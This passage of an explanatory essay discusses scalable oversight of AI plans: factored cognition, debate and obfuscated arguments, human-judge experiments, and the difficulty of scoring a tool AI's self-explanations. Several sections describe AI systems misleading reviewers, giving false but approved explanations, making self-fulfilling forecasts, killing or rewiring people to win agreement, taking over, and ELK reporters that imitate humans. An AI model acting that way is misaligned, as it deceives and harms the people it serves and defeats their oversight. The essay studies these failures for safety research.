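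Extra reviewers don't help with mistakes they all share. If one mistake in ten comes from a misleading map that everyone uses, voting can't reduce the error rate below one part in 10,000, and the council would still misjudge at least one part in roughly one plan in ten.

Reviewers may also disagree because even a small question can be hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper on using AI for safety research, gives the example of deciding how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI is scheming. Experts may disagree about that, and a mistake could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. The paper concludes that dividing the work is useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole.

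According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), some earlier formal work treats people's judgements as defining what is correct, which leaves out human error. The paper instead bases its guarantees on two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A council would have to know both rates before it could rely on such a guarantee.

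### Knowledge that won't fit into a day

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky objected that small judgements, however many there are, may not add up to the understanding a plan requires. He called the arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man in a room follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. He speaks only English, but the notes he passes out are good answers in Chinese. Yudkowsky remarked that even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the man can't use Chinese to order the food he likes.

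A huge team could produce a plan that none of its members understands, and their good intentions would have no effect on it. Yudkowsky asked how people who start the day knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses information about second derivatives. He knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain the method well enough for someone to use it in a design. He thought the team would either never invent it or do so by blindly running a program cleverer than they were. If that program had harmful aims, nobody in the team could notice.

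Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He wanted to start with weak agents that weren't searching for anything harmful, combine them in ways that made them more capable without introducing such a search, and repeat. He thought the dispute was about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and hoped to settle it by testing simple tasks. He conceded that the method couldn't do better than letting a person think for as long as they liked, but he expected even people who each had little time to reach good enough answers eventually.

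Helpers can leave notes for one another, which is how real people came to know calculus, but each helper has to read the notes before adding to them. If a subject takes a hundred days to learn and each helper has only one day, none of them will ever learn it, and adding more helpers won't change that. If the council can instead give one person a year for the hard part, the obstacle is only the time and money this takes. Judging a plan may also take less knowledge than inventing it, though someone deciding whether a design based on second derivatives is safe will probably need some calculus.

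In the autumn of 2018 the research group Ought tested work divided in this way. It gave 103 volunteer programmers a set of mathematical puzzles that required writing code, each of which would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. A player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then left the notes and code for somebody who hadn't seen it before. The players started 40 puzzles and solved four in 48 hours of work. On one puzzle a chain of 41 people made substantial progress but never found the mistake, which was in one line of code, probably because ten minutes wasn't enough to locate it in such a complicated program.

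One player recalled that reading the notes could take the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle.

The experiment is weak evidence against Christiano's idea. Most players had little practice, Ought didn't measure how long they would have taken alone, and many puzzles got very little attention. The players also worked one after another, each inheriting everything from the previous player, whereas in a tree each would have seen only one small question.

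### A very large bureaucracy

In 2022, Wentworth argued that anyone who had worked at a company should have expected the result. He wrote that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but their organisations still do badly because coordinating is hard. He gave the example of a contract drawn up by a business owner, who knows what the business needs, and a lawyer, who knows the law. He would expect a better contract from a single person who knew both.

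He also worried about which answers would reach the top of the tree. Someone far down might ignore the question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is gripping enough, each person who reads it will pass it on. In a tree with millions of people, the messages that get furthest may be the ones people feel most compelled to repeat, even if everyone is honest.

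Several readers replied that AI helpers would differ from office workers because copies of one model don't compete for promotion, and developers can work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy. One reader pointed out that economists mostly explain inefficient organisations by their members' conflicting interests, which copies wouldn't have. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who basically all wanted the same thing and still had coordination problems.

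An engineer in the discussion said that judging parts separately fails because the easiest fix for a problem in one part may be a change to another. A problem with a laser, for example, may be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, and somebody has to know enough about both to see that. Ten people can design a better product than any one of them, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps. The engineer expected a project to collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

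But people do divide some work very well. Wentworth gave the examples of production lines and competitive markets, where a baker can buy flour without knowing how anyone grew the wheat. He was also much more optimistic about dividing mathematics than about dividing anything that involves the real world. A reader added that nearly all start-ups that sell for more than $100 million have over a hundred employees, who presumably contribute to the work. Wentworth replied that some problems can obviously be divided, but using this method to make AI safe requires dividing every problem that comes up. If 99 percent of problems can be divided and a project involves 200 of them, the chance that all 200 can be divided is only about 13 percent.

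This argument is stronger against relying on divided work to solve all of AI safety than against using it to review plans. A council that finds a part nobody can divide can reject the plan or ask a specialist to study that part for longer. It doesn't have to approve a bad plan, though it may reject a good one.

### One false step among many

If a tree of questions is too big to go through, reviewers might only need to check a small part of it, if someone shows them where to look. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having a second AI do this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The two AIs take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information.

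*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second challenges one step. After a few exchanges, they disagree only about which version of a software library the company has installed. A person can look that up without reading the program. If every claim rests on ten others, six exchanges are enough to get from the main claim to any of the million at the bottom.

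Judging a plan part by part works only if the critic can find the weak point. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often prevent this by building a long argument for a false answer, with a mistake somewhere that neither side could locate. They called this an *obfuscated argument*.

There is a simple recipe for making one. Suppose an adviser wants to defend F, the false claim that the transport plan won't hurt the shops. The adviser picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as not and that nobody can easily settle, such as "most customers on Mill Street come on foot". The argument is then

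A, and if A then F

Suppose an adviser defends a false claim, F, with two steps, "A" and "if A then F". In formal logic, "if A then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two steps is wrong, but to find out which, we have to know whether A is true. The adviser can then defend each step with two more of the same kind. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and only one of them is false.

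Now suppose there are N = 1,000 steps, the honest debater can't say which is wrong, and the judge picks one at random. The judge finds the mistake one time in a thousand, and otherwise sees a perfectly good step. A judge who thought at first that the argument was equally likely to be sound or to contain one mistake, and who has now checked k different steps without finding it, should believe the argument is sound with probability

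1 / (2 − k/N)

Suppose a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one mistake, and a judge checks steps at random. If the first step is correct, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50 percent to only 50.03 percent. To reach 95 percent, the judge has to check 948 steps without finding a mistake, so checking only part of the argument saves almost no work. If bad arguments always contained a hundred mistakes, checking thirty steps would find at least one about 96 percent of the time.

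Honest arguments are often long too, so the judge can't simply distrust long ones. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out part of an honest argument about one physics problem, it had about thirty steps and was less than half finished. At some steps, the judge would have needed to be at least 99 percent sure to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to ask. A commenter suggested that the honest debater could point out that the other argument was of this slippery kind. The reply was that an expert may know this only from a feeling they got from doing a lot of physics, which is hard to pass on to a judge.

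Anyone willing to check all 1,000 steps will find the mistake, so the only problem with an argument of that length is the work it takes to check. But debate was supposed to work even for arguments that nobody could ever check in full. Early proofs that it would work assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify themselves.

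### A critic who gives odds

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, supports a claim with several smaller ones. Another, the estimator, estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The two AIs repeat these steps with the claim it picked, and at the end a person judges a small claim directly. The prover gains only if it got the direction right, and it gains more the further off the estimate was.

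Suppose the prover supports a false claim with ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can reject the conclusion and still give each smaller claim a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which 90 percent is only ten points too low. If it hides a mistake the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. So a prover gains very little from hiding a mistake if it doesn't know where the mistake is.

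The main theorem turns this into two guarantees. For d rounds and a number ρ that measures how delicate the argument is, an honest prover can do well against any estimator on nearly all questions, while some estimator can hold any given prover to a limit:

honest prover's average score ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹

any prover's average score ≤ P(its answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a small error that the designers choose. A prover that is often wrong scores less than an honest one, so training should favour honesty. The estimator also needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, as long as each claim rests on a few others. The cost includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q smaller claims, which is 512 for three but about a billion for ten.

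The first guarantee applies only to *stable* arguments. An argument is stable if, whenever each smaller answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and someone claims that most studies do. To overturn the claim, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. If each favourable study is equally likely to be among them, each has a 25 percent chance of being wrong when the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4.

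A claim that holds only if ten smaller claims are all true is more fragile. If exactly one of the ten is always false, and each is equally likely to be that one, then each has a 10 percent chance of being false. The conclusion is always wrong, which makes it ten times as likely to be wrong as any one of the smaller claims, so ρ is 10. Training needs roughly ρᵈ debates to produce a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 1,000 debates, which equals the number of steps at the bottom of the tree, so the new rules save nothing. If ρ were 2, three levels would need about eight debates.

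This is a problem for a plan that is acceptable only if all of its thousand parts are harmless. The council could use the method to judge whether night bus use will fall, if several independent surveys all suggest it won't. But it might get no useful verdict on whether the plan contains even one fatal flaw, because the method rejects arguments that are too fragile, even when they are true.

Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments, because people could always refuse to trust any argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was telling long honest arguments from dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that their method could handle claims that rest on a lot of imprecise evidence, while AIs prove the delicate mathematical claims in Lean. That would help with many scientific questions, but a council can't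 formalize a claim like "no ambulance will arrive late" in Lean.

The theorem also doesn't show how to build the estimator in practice. The proof's procedure needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator as good. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's authors found and fixed the mistake.

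### Harmless parts in a harmful order

Even so, every part of a plan may be fine when the combination isn't, as with the closures of Mill Street and Bridge Street. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, hope that training can solve this problem. In their scheme, a very capable AI divides a task into pieces simple enough for a human-level AI to carry out and judge, then combines the results. Developers reward it when the pieces are acceptable and the final answer passes a correctness test, but nobody judges whether the whole is acceptable. Mai and colleagues suppose that an AI trained this way will learn from the pieces what people want and apply it to the whole, which they call *part-to-complete generalisation*.

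Judging a plan part by part can fail because harmless parts can be combined in a harmful way. Suppose an AI has to book a restaurant that suits everyone in a group, and it has three harmless pieces of code. One asks a person which restaurants they like, another finds a restaurant that everyone likes, and the third books a table. Used in that order, they produce one booking. But the AI could also book a table at every restaurant anyone mentions and only then look for one they all like. If six people each named five different restaurants, it would make thirty bookings. Judging the three pieces more carefully wouldn't help, because the problem is the order in which they are used, which no method that looks only at the parts can detect.

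The remedy is to have people also judge how the parts fit together. Barnes and Christiano had already added such a question to their debates, because dishonest debaters could mislead a judge with statements that were all true. Mai and colleagues suggest allowing only simple combinations. In the restaurant example, banning loops inside other loops would have prevented the extra bookings. Mai and colleagues also warn against making the pieces too simple, since that moves the complicated reasoning into how the pieces are combined, which nobody checks. The AI could also summarize the whole plan for the human-level AI to judge, though the summary might not be accurate.

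Mai and colleagues haven't tested their hypothesis, but they describe how someone could. Non-experts would give feedback on the parts of risky tasks from a specialist field, developers would train an AI on that feedback, and experts would then judge the complete results. A convincing test would need many tasks in which harmless parts become dangerous only in combination. An AI that does well on other tasks may not have had an opportunity to combine harmless parts into something harmful.

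### Experiments with human judges

People have tried both dividing questions and holding debates, with mixed results. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was safe. For some judgements, Google's model Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. When the most common answer of three people was used, accuracy was 62.5 percent without this help and 64.5 percent with it.

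Despite that small gain, people's accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent on questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, while it rose by 11.5 points on the others. So people agreed with Gemini more often, whether or not it was right. In one set of plans, the share of unsafe plans they missed rose from 10.3 percent without help to 15.1 percent with it.

Shi and colleagues caution that they compared groups of judgements and didn't establish that dividing the questions caused the difference. People also had little left to answer in some cases, such as a set of questions about different cultures where Gemini filled in 96 percent of the smaller answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reviewing an AI's own division of a problem than about factored cognition as Christiano imagined it. But a tool AI might well offer a busy council this kind of help.

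Debate did somewhat better in another experiment that month. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). People chose between two statements, read a short debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of them, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When people instead questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, right or wrong, their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

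Carro and colleagues deliberately set a low starting point by making sure that about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the subject. Even so, 57.6 percent isn't far above the 50 percent expected from chance. When several people voted after a debate, with some votes counting more than others, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. They also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, wasn't statistically significant.

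The comparison with a single AI may make debate look better than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that an adviser assigned an answer to defend will sometimes get one it wouldn't have chosen. A fairer comparison would let the adviser give its own answer, because a council would want to know whether debate beats a tool that recommends the plan it considers best.

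*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported an earlier experiment on controversial factual claims, in which human judges were right 70.1 percent of the time after a debate, and debate again did better than a single adviser. That accuracy is useful for one question, but if a plan depended on ten such judgements and their errors were independent, all ten would be right only about 3 percent of the time. Barnes has argued that experiments should test whether judges reach the right answer very reliably, instead of whether debate beats some alternative by a significant margin.

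Carro and colleagues summarise earlier debate experiments, most of them from 2022 to 2024. Debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, since each had a reason to bring up passages the other left out. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judges answer the question directly. A council reviewing a transport plan is closer to this second case, because it can usually read every page. A debate might direct the councillors to the right page, but they would still have to understand it.

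## Why can't a tool AI simply be given the goal of explaining itself?

A debate may lead the councillors to the right page, but someone still has to explain that page to them, and the AI that wrote the plan seems best placed to do it. A tool AI already searches for the plan with the highest score. Its designers could add points for a good explanation, so that the same search would look for one too. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky imagined a user who decides to try this after having to take a dozen answers on faith. He expected new things to go wrong, because the designers would have to define a good explanation in terms a program can score.

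### Four parts that nobody had described

Yudkowsky counted four components of Karnofsky's program that perform difficult tasks, with no explanation of how they do so. They work out what the user wants, predict what each action would lead to, find a good plan without trying every possibility, and explain the plan to the user. The pseudocode for explaining the plan is a single line, "report".

That line is easy to write for a route planner, because people have done the thinking in advance. Programmers knew that drivers want to see the roads, the delays and the arrival time, and that most drivers can read a map, so they built a map display. Karnofsky found this encouraging and thought ordinary software had solved this problem many times. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's reply, he said he could make no sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the map helped him understand the program's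 predictions and why it made them.

Yudkowsky offered a harder case, the winning entry in a million-dollar contest to predict how Netflix customers would rate films. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to find out why it made its predictions. Karnofsky guessed that the people who worked on it had good displays of its reasoning and used them to improve it. He may have been right, but those people were experts building displays for a single task.

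A program that plans in every field can't rely on a display that somebody designed beforehand. It may produce a bus timetable on Monday, a protein on Tuesday and a tax reform on Wednesday, and each time it has to work out for itself what the user needs to see. If a\* is the plan it has chosen, it must find

e\* = argmax S(e, a\*)

where e runs over all the explanations it could give and S scores them. The programmers no longer design the display. They write S, and everything depends on what they put there.

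One reader of the exchange considered having the program display only each plan's score, but that doesn't help a user who suspects the scoring rule is wrong. The same reader pointed out that describing a complicated future in words people can follow takes a great deal of intelligence. The part of the program that writes the description would pick one version and deliver it, without listing alternatives for the user to choose from. A tool AI would then contain a part that isn't a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and the user would know the plan only from that part's description.

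### What would score best?

A simple way to test a proposed S is to ask which output would score highest and whether someone who read it would understand the plan.

Suppose the program scores a point for each councillor who says they understand. An accurate account of the two hundred changes runs to forty pages, and six in ten councillors say they understand it. A one-page story about moving cars onto wider roads leaves out the night buses, and nine in ten say they understand it. They answer honestly, because the story makes sense. The program therefore scores 50% more points for the story than for the accurate account.

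Reviewers have blind spots, and a program rewarded for their approval can find them through search. Explanations make this worse because the program can keep a bad plan and search for a description that gets it approved, instead of having to find a bad plan that happens to pass.

If the designers reward good results and put no constraints on how the program explains itself, a useful falsehood scores as well as the truth. For example, the program could shorten the commute by falsely reporting a gas leak on Mill Street, if that would make drivers avoid it. Yudkowsky also mentioned this possibility, and added that a program rewarded for making people happy would have an incentive to persuade them to take drugs.

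Rewarding accurate beliefs seems better. The program would predict a plan's results, the councillors would say what they expect, and the score would measure how well the two agree. Yudkowsky's version compares the user's beliefs about the relevant consequences with reality, but it is difficult to specify which consequences are relevant. If every correct belief earns a point, the program does best by teaching the councillors thousands of easy facts, such as the length of every kerb. To prevent this, the designers would have to weight each fact by how much it matters to people, which is much of what they hoped the reviewers would judge.

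Even a forecast about something important can be accurate because it caused the outcome it predicted. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay imagined a patient who asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there isn't one, that the patient will inevitably die soon, and that this forecast is 99.999 percent reliable. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which makes the forecast true and also meets the original request, since the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

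The same thing could happen on Mill Street. Let s be the share of its shops that the program says will close, and g(s) the share that do close once people have read the forecast. The forecast is accurate whenever

s = g(s)

and there may be several such values. Suppose a forecast of 10 percent worries nobody, and about 10 percent of the shops close. A forecast of 100 percent frightens off the customers and the banks, and every shop closes. Both forecasts are accurate, so a score for accuracy gives the program no reason to prefer the harmless one. It may even favour the disaster. After the mild forecast, the true figure might turn out to be 5 or 15 percent, but after the frightening one it is reliably 100.

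The designers could score each forecast by what would have happened if nobody had read it. That removes the reward for causing a panic, but the council wants to know what will happen after it reads the plan and acts on it. The designers could also ask what would happen if people carried out each plan, but most plans on a list are never carried out. Armstrong pointed out in *Tools versus agents* that a program which predicts that people will reject a plan can describe it inaccurately, since nobody will find out. It could make every plan except the one it favours sound dreadful. He also worried about a program that keeps predicting how readers will react to its list and revising the list to match. It might stop only when the list contains a single plan that nobody can resist, though he wasn't sure this would happen.

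An exam would be stricter. After reading the explanation, the councillors answer questions about the plan, and the program scores a point for each correct answer. If the program can guess the questions, the highest-scoring explanation is a list of answers to memorise. A large and unpredictable set of questions makes this much harder, and of all these goals the exam probably comes closest to rewarding understanding. But the exam needs an answer key. If the city's engineers write it, the exam covers only what they already know about the plan. If the key comes from the AI's own predictions, councillors who believe a false prediction are marked correct for repeating it.

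The program could instead be scored on whether people agree that its summary was good once they have seen how the plan turned out, but the plan could affect who is left to judge and what they think. Armstrong listed some plans that might score highest, depending on how the designers define agreement. One is to kill everybody and summarise this as "cure all humans", which leaves nobody to disagree. Another is to lobotomise everybody, under the same summary. A third turns the tool into an agent that takes over the world and rewires people's minds until they endorse what it told them. These examples need a superintelligent program, but a milder form of the problem can arise without one. If a transport plan makes part of the city unaffordable, the people it harmed may have moved away by the time the council asks residents whether the summary was fair.

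### Matching the calculation

The designers could ignore people's reactions and score an explanation only on how well it matches the program's internal calculation. If length is unlimited, the highest-scoring explanation is the whole calculation, which for Deep Blue would be billions of move sequences. If the designers limit the length, the highest-scoring explanation is the one that fits in the most information, and it could be written in a code that people can't read.

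Anthropic has built a system with a goal of this kind. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from the lists of numbers, called activations, that a language model computes as it reads and writes. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a text z. A second copy sees only the text and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training reduces the average error

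‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the second copy's reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains why the researchers didn't score accuracy directly. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can mark the explanation right or wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this formula doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the same subject as the activation. When they began with plain copies of the model, the first copy wrote nonsense. So they trained both copies on summaries written by Claude before rewarding reconstruction, and added a penalty that helped keep the text readable. The finished systems recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. People can read the texts mainly because of the training on summaries and the penalty, not because of the goal of reconstruction.

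*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested how much the results depend on the starting summaries by training a system of the same kind on a small open model, using summaries in which Claude had been asked to make every statement false. This system recovered 68 percent of the variation, compared with 70 percent for one trained on ordinary summaries, but 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. For example, it might call a baking recipe a text about dogs. Even in the ordinary system, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during the training that rewarded reconstruction.

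One likely reason is that the texts usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word carries much of the information. The second copy may also have learned to decode the false claims, if Claude tended to invent similar falsehoods about similar texts. The training did remove material that carried no information. When the experimenters had every summary end with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 rounds. But training on this goal does little to discourage falsehoods that the other copy can decode.

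The experiment used a small, dated model and less data than Anthropic did. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers judged 64 percent of claims about a text's general theme plausible, but only 24 percent of claims about details. The texts can still be useful as clues. In one test, an AI investigator had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. According to Anthropic, it succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the texts and in less than 3 percent without them. The company reads the texts for recurring themes and looks for other evidence before trusting them. An expert team can work this way, but a general theme is little help to a council that needs to know whether a particular bridge will jam.

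The explanations are also long. At 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) per activation, a 1,000-token answer would come with 150,000 tokens of explanation, about the length of a long novel.

### Why adding more goals doesn't settle it

People who understand a plan tend to say so, hold accurate beliefs about it, pass exams on it and stand by their opinion later, so designers could score an explanation by these signs. But people can show all of them without understanding the plan, and a program that searches for the highest score will produce them in whichever way is easiest. If the score doesn't depend on how people respond, nothing in it makes the explanation useful to them.

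The designers could combine the goals, and each one they add rules out some bad explanations. For instance, requiring the user to pass an exam with unpredictable questions would rule out a soothing story. But the forecast that killed the patient would still meet nearly all of the goals, because the patient understood the words, could have answered questions about them, and was correct in believing them.

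A program with such a goal may still explain itself honestly. The true explanation for a route to the airport is short, and inventing a more convincing one would take extra work. A weak search will often find an honest explanation first. The risk of deception grows with the complexity of the plan and the power of the search, and tool AI is most valuable when both are high. A complex plan makes the honest explanation longer and harder to follow, while a powerful search makes a convincing alternative easier to find.

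Armstrong also considered defining a good summary without reference to anyone's reaction. He expected the program to sacrifice anything the definition left out, such as people's freedom to run their own lives. In his view, the definition then takes the place of the utility function that Karnofsky had hoped to make less important, and it has to be right for the same reasons.

People also can't find the rule the way they would choose a route, by comparing several options and picking the best. Suppose the program shows the council five summaries of the same transport plan, each written under a different rule. The councillors can tell which summary is clearest and which they like most. But to tell which is most faithful, they would have to check each one against the plan, which they asked to have summarized because they couldn't understand it.

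They can make the comparison on toy problems, where they know what the summary should contain, but a rule that works for a village with three streets may fail for a city. Armstrong thought the best remaining option was spot checks, which he called "hardly weighty as a security measure". Suppose engineers spend months investigating one plan in twenty, chosen at random. If the program has misdescribed thirty plans, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. If it has misdescribed only one, the chance is 5 percent, even though that plan could be the most important one.

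### The reply from language models

Anyone who has used a chatbot can object that AI already explains itself. A language model can give its reasons for closing Mill Street in a few paragraphs, and it changes the vocabulary, examples and length if the explanation is for a bus driver or a ten-year-old. It can also choose between a table, a timetable and a worked example, even though no programmer prepared any of them. Nobody wrote down S, and the model instead learned from an enormous number of explanations that people wrote for each other and from people's judgements of its own attempts.

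Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a similar case about human values. MIRI's researchers had often stressed how hard it would be to specify what people want, because human values are complicated. Yet GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said. It could also tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and say so in plain words. Barnett concluded that specifying values was easier than MIRI had suggested. He quotes one of MIRI's own research agendas, according to which it is hopelessly difficult to write a rule that recognises cats in pictures, but a system can learn to recognise them from examples. If models can learn about cats and human values from examples, they can probably learn what makes an explanation clear.

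Unlike a map display, a model can also adapt to what a particular person has misunderstood. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that models keep track of what a user knows and step in to help during a conversation. If a user says they know nothing about gravitational waves, later explanations should allow for that. If a councillor wrongly assumes that the plan keeps the night buses, the model might correct them before the vote without being asked. In the process, the user would also better understand how the model works.

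Researchers are extending this to the model's own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to describe parts of a network's internal state in words. For example, if a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good explanation would be "city names".

The best evidence that a model's own explanations carry real information comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 language models short descriptions of cases and asked for a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. A typical question was whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers then took a similar case from the same data, differing in one or two respects such as the patient's age, and had five other AI models predict the first model's answer to it. Each predicted once without seeing the explanation and once after reading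 it. The score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the score is 0.09/0.30, so the explanations have removed 30 percent of the errors.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations removed between 11 and 37 percent of the errors, depending on the model. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models' explanations of themselves contain information about how they decide that an outsider can't work out from their answers.

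Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it avoids active measures when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. But they didn't find that misleading explanations were mainly hiding prejudice. In predictions of people's incomes, such explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the second case changed the person's education, while changing their sex or race made no difference. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the facts that mattered most.

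This experiment is a version of the exam, and it works because the researchers could get the answer key by asking the model what it would say about a different patient. The council could likewise check whether the explanation lets its engineers predict what the AI would recommend if Bridge Street were closed for repairs. Correct predictions would show that the engineers understand how the AI chooses plans, but not that they can predict what the plan will do to the city, which the AI may have got wrong.

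### Knowing what an explanation is

Language models largely remove the objection that a general program couldn't determine what to show people. In 2012 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone could build a "report" function for every field without first defining understanding, but in 2026 many people use something close to one every day.

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never doubted a very intelligent AI could learn to predict what people would say or approve of. He thought the difficulty was getting an idea into the AI's preferences, so that it acts on the idea, and not only into its predictions. A swindler, for example, can know what an honest explanation would sound like and still not give one. Another participant thought the distinction was less clear for GPT-4, since it gives a helpful reply by predicting one. That seems fair for a model that has only learned to imitate good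 explanations, but developers then train models to earn high scores, which brings back the problem of choosing S.

The scores often come from people who read two answers and pick the better one. If they pick the answer that makes them feel they understand, training rewards that feeling, and experiments have found that this kind of training can make wrong answers more convincing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that a model's account of its own answer comes from introspection, and warns that a coherent explanation may be misleading because the model is flattering the user or making things up. Asking the same question again can also produce a different answer and explanation, the paper notes. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest this is too pessimistic as a general verdict, but their study measured how well explanations helped other AI models, so it doesn't show how much a person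 would have understood.

### Beyond the answers people can check

Better training data would help with plans that people can check. For other plans, developers have to hope that the habit of explaining honestly carries over. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines how this could fail, using the example of an AI that operates a vault with a diamond inside. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and chooses a series whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those videos look good because the actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict such a video, the AI must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculation.

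The owner wants to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there, so developers could add a component called a reporter and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A *direct translator* reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answer in every case that people judge correctly. Their answers differ when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

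Mistakes in the human labels make training favour the wrong reporter. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 1 percent wrong. The direct translator answers those 100 cases correctly and loses points, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets a perfect score. If there are no mistakes, the two score equally, and nobody knows which one training would produce. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so they count any plausible failure against a proposal. They don't claim that developers would usually get the human simulator, and translating the AI's existing knowledge may well be simpler to learn.

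"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers a harder test for the reporter, the model trained to answer questions about what the AI knows. One person could operate the vault and deliberately try to fool the others, then label the cases truthfully. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. It wouldn't catch one that draws the best possible conclusions using human ideas, because that reporter could see through any trick a person could think of and still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody knows.

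AI assistants could help people label more cases by teaching them the missing physics. But learning to predict something may take much less computing power than learning to explain it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a future program that predicts how proteins fold, which might need far less computing power to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Developers who can train only the first program would have no labels for the cases it can't explain, which could include Yudkowsky's cancer protein.

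People might instead adopt whatever picture of the world makes the best predictions, even if they could never have discovered it themselves. This could fail too, because the best picture might use unfamiliar concepts, none of which corresponds to a diamond or a robber. Someone who had learned to use it could predict every frame of the video and still be unable to tell the owner whether the diamond was there.

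## What would a general notion of understanding have to provide?

The vault example shows that accurate prediction isn't enough for understanding. A person who understands a plan can also explain why its important results follow. This standard is clear enough for a driver looking at a route, but a program can't apply it to a protein or a tax reform until someone specifies which results are important and what counts as an explanation.

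Suppose somebody managed this and wrote a rule U(h, a) that measures how well a person h understands a plan a. An explanation e would then be worth

U(h after e, a) − U(h, a)

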